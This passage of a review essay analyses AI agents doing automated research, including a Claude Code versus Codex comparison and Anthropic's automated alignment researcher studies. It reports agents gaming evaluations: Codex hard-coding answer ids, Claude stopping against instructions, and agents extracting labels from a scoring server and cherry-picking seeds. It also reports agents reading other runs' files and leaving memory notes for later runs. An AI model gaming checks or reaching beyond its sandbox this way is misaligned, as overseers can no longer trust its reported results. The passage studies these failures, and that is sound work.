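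These numbers are unsuitable for forecasting. The R² of 0.93 after the bug fixes is weak evidence, because a best-so-far curve can only rise and is therefore easy to fit. When Li shuffled the same results, the average R² was still 0.81, and one shuffle in twenty matched or beat 0.93. The fitted values also do not match the scores. The agents' gap to the limit of 0.994 shrank by 56% between experiments 50 and 500, whereas *c* = 0.11 implies 22%. The agents' results also include a score of at least 0.9949, which is above that limit.

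Li also supports the model with a match between two exponents, but the match is probably a coincidence. Over the full campaign, the chance of a new best score fell roughly as *N*^(−0.34), the same exponent as the curve. Li expects the two to match if scores are spread evenly near the limit, because the chance of an improvement is then proportional to the gap. But under that assumption, an improvement also closes half the gap on average, so the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, which gives *c* = 1 rather than 0.34. Both figures also include the jumps from bug fixes, which makes a coincidence more likely.

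Random search has a better-founded theory. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) shows that the loss near the best settings is roughly quadratic. The share of designs within a gap *g* of the best is then proportional to *g*^(*d*/2), where *d* is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. The best of *N* random designs lies about where this share equals 1/*N*, so the gap shrinks as *N*^(−2/*d*) and *c* = 2/*d*. Under this theory, *c* = 0.77 means that between two and three choices mattered. That is plausible here, although the theory assumes settings that vary smoothly and Li's were mostly discrete. The theory does not apply to the agents, because their proposals depend on earlier results.

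Single agent runs generally don't improve along a smooth curve. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected progress curves from 13 public sources and found long flat stretches with rare jumps. Li's agents show the same pattern, with a best score of 0.9852 after both 50 and 100 experiments. Given the first 5 to 20% of a run, neither language models nor a curve-fitting method predicted the rest better, across sources, than assuming the best score so far would not change. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a gain in 81% of cases where the run had stopped improving. Forecasts were more useful when they drew on many runs of the same task, and could then rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come.

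A sounder way to measure convergence is to test each stage on data the agent never sees. Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Search to Research* for agents looking for signals that predict stock returns. They saved the agent's current choice after each of ten iterations and scored it on a later period, without showing the agent the result. They fitted a similar curve, but to scores that could fall as well as rise, whereas a best-so-far curve on validation data cannot show a decline. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 13.9 to 33.5 between the third and sixth iterations and was still at 33.5 at the end. Claude Opus 5 kept improving, from 75.5 to 87.7 to 92.5.

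How quickly a search converges also depends on the task and the size of the search space. *AlphaLab* (2026), a system tested on language-model training, GPU code and traffic forecasting, made most of its progress in the first 10 to 15 experiments, and its best score was usually within 5% of the final value by experiment 25 to 30.

### Agents against random search

Li's main evidence that the agents searched well is that they scored 0.985 at 50 experiments, compared with 0.965 for random search. For the random search, Li sampled designs uniformly from the list of options and trained them from scratch. The 0.02 difference is only slightly larger than the measurement error expected with 177 clips, though testing both on the same clips reduces that error somewhat.

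A more serious problem is that the agents had a head start. Their 50 experiments are the first 50 after the last bug fix. By then they had worked for nearly three weeks and had found V-JEPA 2, while random search began with no earlier results. A fair comparison would either count the agents' experiments from the first day or let random search start from the same leaderboard.

Random search would also have found the decisive choice, the V-JEPA 2 backbone, quickly. V-JEPA 2 made up a fifth of the backbone options, so ten random designs would have an 89% chance of including it. The agents took ten days to propose it. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents if V-JEPA 2 was on the list only because they had put it there.

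*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a head start can matter when comparing a language model with conventional search. On eight small classification datasets, the language model seemed to start far ahead, with 88.7% accuracy after one evaluation compared with 83.7% for random search. But that first result came from a fixed default configuration that the software tested before calling the model. When random search got the same default, the language model's lead shrank to 0.2 percentage points after two evaluations and disappeared by the fifth. The model's own suggestions added nothing on held-out data. These tasks involved only choosing a standard model and its settings, so the result may not carry over to Li's larger search space, but Li's study lacks the same control.

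Li also reports only one campaign, and luck can determine the outcome of such comparisons. When Ferreira and colleagues ran CMA-ES three times on autoresearch, the best run scored 0.9741 bits per byte, better than any other run in their main comparison, and the worst scored a mediocre 0.9829.

In the two searches over the agents' own results, however, random search appears to be faster than the agents. Li took the 3,003 results from after the last bug fix, shuffled them 1,000 times and computed how the best score would have grown. After 500 experiments, the best score was 0.9944 in the shuffled order and 0.9901 in the agents' real order. TPE, choosing from the same results, reached 0.9949.

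This does not count against the agents. The shuffled search draws from designs the agents had already selected, so it avoids most of the bad ones. Its first draw can also be a design that the agents could propose only after learning from earlier experiments. Any search that learns will look slow next to its own results in random order, because its best results come late and shuffling moves them forward.

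### Measuring the variety of the search

Li used entropy to measure how widely the agents were searching:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of recent experiments that used a given configuration. With natural logarithms, *e*^*H* is the number of configurations that would give the same variety if the agents used them all equally often. *H* rose to about 2.8 early on, equivalent to 16 configurations. It then fell to 0.8, or about two, as the agents concentrated on V-JEPA 2, and later rose to 3.8, or about 45.

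Human instructions caused at least part of the second rise. Li's prompt required each batch of ideas to include at least one without V-JEPA 2 and at least one without Zipformer. Entropy also measures only variety, so a search that tried many useless designs would score high.

Li measured specialization by comparing the mix of designs that Claude and Gemini proposed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 when two agents make the same choices equally often and 0.69 when their choices never overlap. The divergence jumped to 0.48 when the second agent became active, then fell to about 0.13. Both agents read the same leaderboard, which probably drew them towards the same designs. Anthropic's parallel alignment researchers also lost diversity. The size of the effect in Li's study is uncertain because changes to the logging left 78% of the experiments without a reliable record of which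 agent proposed them.

Requiring variety is one way to keep a search from narrowing. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tests a more drastic way, deleting most of the search's history, on a programming contest and a task of speeding up low-level code. A team of four agents stopped improving as its history accumulated. Deleting every agent's session and all earlier candidates except the best restarted progress, and the final results were up to 15% better than those of parallel agents with the same budget. Li's agents kept their leaderboard throughout, so their progress after the bug fixes may have been slow partly because of how the search was organized, not just because little was left to find.

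## Claude Code and Codex given the same task and metric

Li's two agents shared a leaderboard, so it is hard to tell how either would have behaved alone. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the same problem, instructions and starting file, and ran each agent on its own three times.

The problem came from their own app, a Telegram bot that checks whether users have memorized passages of the Quran. A speech-recognition service turns each user's recording into Arabic text without vowel marks. The agent had to write a program that identifies which verses the user recited and splits the text by verse. Looking up exact quotations would not be enough, because the service gets words wrong and users repeat phrases, start again or skip verses. If a recording is not a recitation, the program should abstain.

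The data were 258 transcripts of real recordings, four of them not recitations. Before the first run, Askarbekuly and colleagues stored a hash of the data and the evaluator, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The score had three parts:

score = detection error + split error + abstention error

Detection error measures how often the program finds the wrong set of verses. Split error is the share of words it assigns to the wrong verse, and abstention error is the share of non-recitations it fails to reject. Lower scores are better. Each run started from a program that always abstains, which scores 2.0 because its detection and split errors are at their maximum and its abstention error is zero.

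The loop followed autoresearch, with the evaluator, instructions and reference text read-only. The agent saved each experiment as a git commit. A run could last for 30 experiments or one hour, whichever came first, and the instructions allowed the agent to stop earlier only after about 15 experiments without improvement. Claude Code used Opus 4.8 and Codex used GPT-5.5, both at "high" reasoning effort.

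### The scores and the code

| Run | Best score | Experiments | Changes kept | Lines of code | Hard-coded verse ids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 9 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 10 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 11 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 24 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 14 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 21 | 486 | 41 |

Codex averaged 0.0071 and Claude 0.0783. The worst Codex run beat the best Claude run by a factor of six. Anyone who read only the scores would conclude that Codex had found a far better method.

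The last column changes that reading. It shows how many verse ids were written into each final program, which a short script could count because every verse in the data has a six-digit id. Codex's programs contained 19 to 41, and Claude's contained none. One entry in Codex 1 matched the garbled transcript of a single recording and returned the right verse for it. Codex 3 had a rule that merged the text of two verses if certain words were missing, which also fitted one recording. Such rules improve the score on recordings already in the evaluator but do not help with recordings from new users.

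The evaluator made this easy. There was no held-out set, and whenever a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the correct verse ids. Both agents could see these ids, and the instructions did not forbid using them.

All six programs used much the same method. They standardized spelling variants, used short runs of words to find the likely chapter, and then aligned the transcript with the text by dynamic programming, which finds the best way to match two sequences when words are missing or extra. After 13 experiments, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, about half of Claude's (lower is better). The rest of its lead came later, as it added special cases for the remaining failures. Codex 1 and Codex 3 ended with better scores than the answer key, which scored about 0.008 because the labels of two recordings were inconsistent.

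In its notes, Claude rejected special cases for single recordings and called the remaining failures "structurally unwinnable". Askarbekuly and colleagues treat Claude's early stopping as restraint, but stopping early also went against the instructions. None of the six runs had 15 failed experiments, and only Codex 1 used all 30. At the pace the paper reports, the other five runs had at least 20 minutes left. If a Claude run had used its full budget, it might have scored better or started memorizing too.

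The code shows that Codex's lead was inflated. It was still unclear whether Claude's method was better, because nobody had yet tested either method on new recordings.

### The second study

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues put 151 recordings in a training set and held out 107, including two of the four non-recitations. They told both agents, in the same words, that a held-out set existed and that memorized answers would not transfer. They removed the correct ids from the failure report and isolated each run from the others. After each run, the researchers themselves scored the final program on the held-out recordings.

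| Run | Training score | Held-out score | Held-out detection + split | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 | 12 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 | 7 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 | 8 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 | 20 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 | 8 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 | 22 |

The script found no verse ids in any of the new programs or in six exploratory runs with two other tools, Cursor and Antigravity.

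On detection and split together, Codex averaged 0.085 ± 0.004 and Claude 0.121 ± 0.031 (standard deviations). The order reverses on the full score, where Codex averaged 0.251 and Claude 0.121, because Codex 2 classified one of the two non-recitations as a recitation, which adds a 0.5 penalty. Codex's three programs made one such error in six decisions and Claude's made none, which is too little evidence to show that Claude's programs are less prone to this error.

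The evidence that Codex's method transfers better is also weak. Claude 1 was within 0.0003 of the best Codex run and beat the other two Codex runs. If the agents were equally good, a ranking at least this favourable to Codex would occur by chance about one time in five. The averages differ by the equivalent of two to four of the 105 held-out recitations. Codex's consistency is more striking, since all three of its programs had the same detection error.

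Before the study, Askarbekuly and colleagues predicted that Codex's scores would drop much more than Claude's on held-out data. They report that the results confirmed this, with average drops of 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude, but excluding the missed rejection reduces Codex's average drop to 0.065.

A program can overfit even with no verse ids in its code. Codex 1 and Codex 3 reached training scores about ten times better than their held-out scores. Most of this extra fitting was probably wasted effort, since Codex 2 stopped after eight experiments with a much worse training score, yet its detection and split results on held-out data were almost as good as those of the longer runs. The count of verse ids would also miss special cases that rely on words instead of ids, like the merging rule in the first study, and it covers only the main file, though the agents could also write helper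 files.

### Why the memorization stopped

The held-out set, the warning about it, the failure reports and the isolation of the runs all changed between the studies. Any of the last three could have stopped the memorization. The warning gave the agents a reason not to memorize, the new failure reports removed the easiest source of answers, and isolation prevented a run from copying an earlier program that contained ids. The held-out set alone could not have changed the agents' behaviour, because an agent that does not know about it sees the same score as before.

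Separating these effects would take runs that differ in only one respect. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 conditions with three runs each, or 48 runs per agent. Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the most useful next experiment would vary only the warning. They still credit the change to "one paragraph of disclosure" in their conclusion, which their design cannot establish.

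Some indirect evidence suggests that withholding the answers matters. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents train models on eight datasets. When the agents saw only a score for each model, validation and held-out results stayed close. When the agents could read the validation examples and the prompt told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. But access to the examples was not the only difference between the two setups, which also differed in the prompt and, for some tasks, the size of the validation set.

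They also tried giving agents a single bit after each experiment, which indicated only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The agents did about as well as with full scores. This feedback limits overfitting because the final model can depend on the validation data only through the sequence of yes and no answers. If there are *N* possible sequences and *n* validation examples, then with probability 1 − δ the validation error rate differs from the true one by at most

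√( ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*) )

For 50 experiments with seven improvements, *N* is about 14 million. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.007, the difference is at most 4.7 percentage points. With 151 examples, as in the Quran study, the same formula gives a bound of 27 points, which is too loose to be useful. A loop with so few examples needs a held-out set even if the agent gets very little feedback.

### Do the two agents really differ?

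Askarbekuly and colleagues call Claude a "generalizer" and Codex a "metric-maximizer", but say that the labels describe these programs and not lasting traits of the agents. That caution is justified because the study covered only one task, with three runs per agent. With so few runs, even complete separation between the two agents' results has a one-in-twenty chance of arising by luck. The agents ran on different days, so a change to either company's service could have affected one and not the other. Each company defines "high" effort for itself, so the setting may not mean the same amount of computation for both agents. One of the agents also helped write the test software.

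On other tasks, both agents have taken shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested older versions of both agents on 145 well-specified programming problems with visible test answers. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three cases and Codex in one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took them in 71% of the compared runs and GPT-5.4 in 51%. Claude agents also hacked their rewards in Anthropic's automated alignment research.

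*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger programs. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. Most such gaps came from features that failed to work together, not from deliberate cheating. In the worst case, Codex produced a "C compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table because its visible score was higher.

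*What Counts as a Mistake?* (Al Mdfaa, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, tested the two agents on the app's next step, labelling the differences between what a user recited and the correct verse. Claude Code with Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6-Astra both scored 0.892 out of 1. Each model had only one run, and the agents never received a score on the test data, so the result doesn't show whether newer models would still memorize answers.

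### Leaks between runs

During the second study, a Codex run read the first study's logs and a Claude run's unfinished program. The Codex run was working in a git worktree, a separate folder that shares one database of saved versions with the project's other worktrees. *AblateCell* (2026) uses worktrees partly because this sharing makes them quick to create. The sharing also means that worktrees are not isolated from an agent that can run git commands, although *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) describes them as "completely isolated".

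Claude twice used its long-term memory feature to save advice for "future runs on this repo". The notes had no effect because the memory depended on the folder's path, and no later run used the same path.

Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated Codex run and a Claude run that had started in a folder containing the test data. They gave each new run its own copy of the project, with a single commit and no test data. They could not fix the first study, in which all six runs had shared a database. They argue that copying could not explain the memorization, because Claude's program contained no verse ids. But a Codex run could have copied from an earlier Codex run, and then the three Codex runs would not be independent.

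Answers leaked through git can have a large effect on benchmark scores. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the git history of some bug-fixing tasks included the correct fixes. Removing that history lowered Opus 4.7's success rate by 8 points, and none of the eight models tested did better without it. Agents can also learn to look for these leaks during training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a small model on bug fixing and found that the share of attempts that looked in git for later versions rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

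### Five design rules

Askarbekuly and colleagues draw five rules from these failures:

1. Keep held-out data that the loop never touches. Have people score the final program on them, and report the difference from the training score.
2. Let failure reports show the input and the program's prediction, but never the correct answer.
3. Start every run from a new copy of the project with a single commit. Leave out other branches, old logs and test data instead of telling the agent not to look.
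4. After every run, check the agent's memory, global settings and account data for anything that could reach the next run, and never reuse a folder path.
5. Report the parts of the score separately, and write down predictions before the experiment.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) goes further on the fourth rule. Its test software gives each Claude Code or Codex run a new configuration folder containing only login details and minimal settings. This is safer than relying on new folder paths, which would not stop an agent from saving something in its global settings.

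*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of a design similar to the first two rules on Kaggle competitions. Software outside the agent's control scored every program on the same hidden labels, and the program to submit was chosen using a separate set of data. After 72 hours, the agents ranked 18 percentile points higher than agents that scored their own programs. Choosing the program on the search data instead gave almost the same result, so the separate set contributed little. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier systems came mostly from inconsistent scoring. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) also keeps its held-out data out of the search and scores the chosen models on them once, at the end.

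None of the five rules requires anyone to read the final program, although that is how Askarbekuly and colleagues found the memorization. Held-out tests do not always replace this check. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude Code's programs passed the hidden tests with shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. The agent's own notes help only some of the time. In 59% of the 681 *BAITBENCH* runs that two AI judges classed as reward hacking, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned its validity.

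Bertran and colleagues offer an automatic check for overfitting. They gave a new agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, but no validation data. A description that short can usually convey a general method, but not a long list of memorized answers. The new agent fell clearly short of the original result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only six of the other 64.

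### Errors in the labels

Both agents identified the same training recording as probably mislabelled because the number of verses looked wrong, and neither tried to fit it. People checked the label after the studies, found that the agents were right, and corrected it. Another drawback of memorization is that a program that stores the recorded answer reproduces its mistakes and makes them harder to notice.

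Agreement between agents does not prove that a label is wrong. In Al Mdfaa and colleagues' follow-up, six runs agreed on an answer that differed from the human label on five items. Four of those items involved a spelling rule that the researchers had adopted deliberately and that the agents could not have worked out from the text. Such disagreements can help a reviewer choose which items to check, but a person still has to decide what the rule should be.

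### The program in production

The app now uses the agent-written program with the best held-out score, 0.079 (lower is better), which matches Codex 3. It replaced a program that people had built by hand and improved over several months, which scored 0.760. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement. But 0.5 of the old program's score came from failing to reject one non-recitation. On detection and split alone, it scored 0.26, so the new program is about three times better. The new program found the right verses in 99 of the 105 held-out recitations (94.3%), compared with 87 for the old one.

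The comparison does not put agents and people under equal conditions. The old program predates the metric, so nobody had optimized it for this score, though its developers had tuned it on about 20 of the same recordings. The new program's score is also probably slightly too high, because Askarbekuly and colleagues used the held-out results to choose it.

They also tried combining the two agents' programs. One combination abstained whenever either program did, which worsened the held-out score to 0.098 because it rejected genuine recitations. Another chose between the programs when they disagreed, but it improved the score by only 0.0003 and would have required maintaining both. They therefore deployed the single program, kept the old one as a fallback, and added an automatic test that blocks updates that make the deployed program worse.

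## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic ran two studies in 2026 in which teams of Claude agents did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In April the agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. In August they tried to train bad behaviours such as deception out of small open models. The agents' best methods outscored those of human researchers in both studies, but the humans worked under tighter limits. The April study's headline score was also measured on test data that the agents could query without limit.

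### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task. They could not reliably tell which answers were right, so the training data would contain their mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the people.

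An experiment consists of three training runs, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples, and the researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, the level the student could reach with perfect supervision.

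The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test examples right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has a PGR of (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. To reach a PGR of 0.97, it would have to get 79.4% right. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. In this example, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

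A student can outperform its teacher because a large model has already learned much about the task in pretraining, and even faulty labels can bring that knowledge out. How well this works depends on the task. Burns and colleagues often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks with their largest students, but only about a tenth when the models predicted which chatbot responses people prefer.

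### The April study

Anthropic's agents worked on the harder kind of task, predicting which of two chatbot responses is better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents each had their own workspace, and they shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. The workspaces contained no correct labels, so to score a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

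After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Before that, two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

The 0.23 is a reasonable baseline but a poor measure of what people can do. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the researchers' code.

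One of the agents' simpler methods scored 0.68, which suggests that the baseline was easy to beat. The method trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This is a fairly small variation on training on confident labels, one of the four methods the researchers had tuned, but it roughly tripled their best score.

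### One of the discovered methods

A more elaborate method, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels before the student learns from them.

1. The untrained student compares responses A and B under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. The program records how strongly it prefers A each time.
2. A statistical model estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example. It uses the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether teacher and student agree.
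3. Bayes' rule combines the teacher's label and the student's preference into a probability that A is better.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions then go back into step 2, and the cycle runs twice.

For example, suppose the student gives A a 70% chance of being better. The teacher chooses B, and on examples like this one it is right 60% of the time, whichever response is better. The probability that A is better is then

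(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the label changes from B to a slight preference for A. If the student had no preference, the result would be 0.40 and the teacher's choice would stand. The method can therefore correct labels only where the student already has a useful opinion.

### How the agents gamed the evaluation

Wen and colleagues had also prepared two other tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking programs. They kept these out of the main search because the agents found ways to solve them without the teacher. Across the three tasks, the agents used five kinds of reward hack:

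- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- The programs came from several language models, so that the style of any one model would not give the labels away. Agents grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
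- Agents also wrote tests for the programs, ran them, and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the model that scored best on the server. In an extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation of models and then repeated the process.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the submission with the higher score had the right answer. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

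The first three hacks defeat the purpose of the experiment, because the teacher stands in for people who have no other way to check the answers. The last two exploit the scoring server. Cherry-picking seeds produces the selection effect, and training new models from the winner bases later results on a lucky one. Extracting five labels would barely change the score. With 1,000 test examples, a gap of 20 percentage points is 200 correct answers, so five more would add at most 0.025 to the PGR. But an agent that repeated this for every example could learn all the labels.

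Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others.

Scoring the methods on a different kind of test data did not expose the shortcuts either. Half of each test set came from another source or from harder problems, and the shortcuts in mathematics and code worked on that half too. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

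### What the 0.97 measures

The 0.97 comes from a test set that the agents could query without limit. Wen and colleagues call the set held-out but acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the hacks do not invalidate the results. But the selection effect remains, and it inflates the scores of honest agents too.

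Selection probably explains only a small part of the improvement. In the example with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, the difference between a PGR of 0.23 and 0.97 is about 15 percentage points of accuracy. If the test set had 1,000 examples, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 equally good models would add at most about 4.5 points, or 0.23 in PGR. An agent that trains each generation from the last winner could gain more from selection. So the agents very likely found much better methods than the baseline, but a PGR of 0.97 does not establish that they closed nearly all of the gap.

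### Transfer to other tasks and to production

The transfer tests are better evidence because they used datasets that the agents had not used to develop the methods. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and code. They could retune the hyperparameters but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code.

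Wen and colleagues then tried one method, EM Posterior, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. As the worked example suggests, the method failed because the model's own preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences badly, since they asked the model to answer A or B without reasoning first.

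Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) repeats this, as does Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 454* (2026). But that method, EM Posterior, scored 0.78, well below the agents' best score of 0.97. The trial shows that one good laboratory method did not transfer, but it did not test the best one.

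### The August study

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried had about 30 minutes on one GPU to retrain a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents could not use a stronger model to write the training data.

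The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents optimized the geometric mean of the results, which is low for methods that work on only some of the benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is zero.

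| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
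| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The design closed some of the loopholes from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they could not extract labels by changing one answer at a time. Before each run, a second Claude model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. The data for a held-out benchmark was stored in a user account that the agents could not access.

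A task with ready-made benchmarks is a favourable case. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that many tasks in alignment research lack clear criteria and are ones people judge badly. On such tasks, they argue, optimization would skew the agents' mistakes towards those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to this kind of work. The title of another version of their report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

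### Gains beyond the benchmarks

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues retrained models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

The third test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. A judge then rates the behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The retrained models scored better on almost every type of failure, but some gains were much smaller than on the benchmarks. The Petri score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the best method had closed 82% of the benchmark gap. The score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

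Past some point, a higher leaderboard rank also brought little further improvement in behaviour. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 on Petri, about the same as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of these two failures, but in both cases the later part of the search seems to have improved the benchmarks more than the behaviour.

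When teams optimized a single benchmark, the gains hardly transferred to others. One team closed 71% of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark it optimized. On the two other benchmarks from the same set, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three teams that each optimized one jailbreak benchmark had the same problem.

Anthropic's claim on its website that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. Methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but the samples were so small that a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. The score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but chance alone would seldom lower all ten scores. Chen and colleagues explain in their appendix that the check rules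 out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%, but it compares the agents' best method with the average human proposal. The 85% is averaged over several runs, each of which tried about 150 methods, and the 20% is averaged over six proposals. In the fairer comparison in Anthropic's text, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which works out at 82% against about 68%.

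Even this comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The researchers could not run experiments or revise the idea after seeing a score. The agents received a score after every attempt, and Chen and colleagues point out that the selection effect inflates the agents' best result.

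The scoring also penalizes untested ideas heavily. Chen and colleagues had human proposals for seven of the ten failures, and on three of these, no proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A proposal scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve, a problem its author might have fixed after seeing the result. The five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, or about 32 agent-hours of trial and error.

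A separate experiment compares the ideas more fairly. Chen and colleagues gave 30 agent runs a human proposal as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own. Both groups had the same feedback and budget and reached similar scores, so the human proposals were no better as starting points than the agents' own. All the agents began by reading a survey of published research, so the result does not show that they could do without human ideas.

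Anthropic, like Chen and colleagues, treats the result mainly as support for having agents search for promising methods and people refine them. Cost is one argument for this division of labour, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting GPUs, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

### Keeping parallel agents from converging

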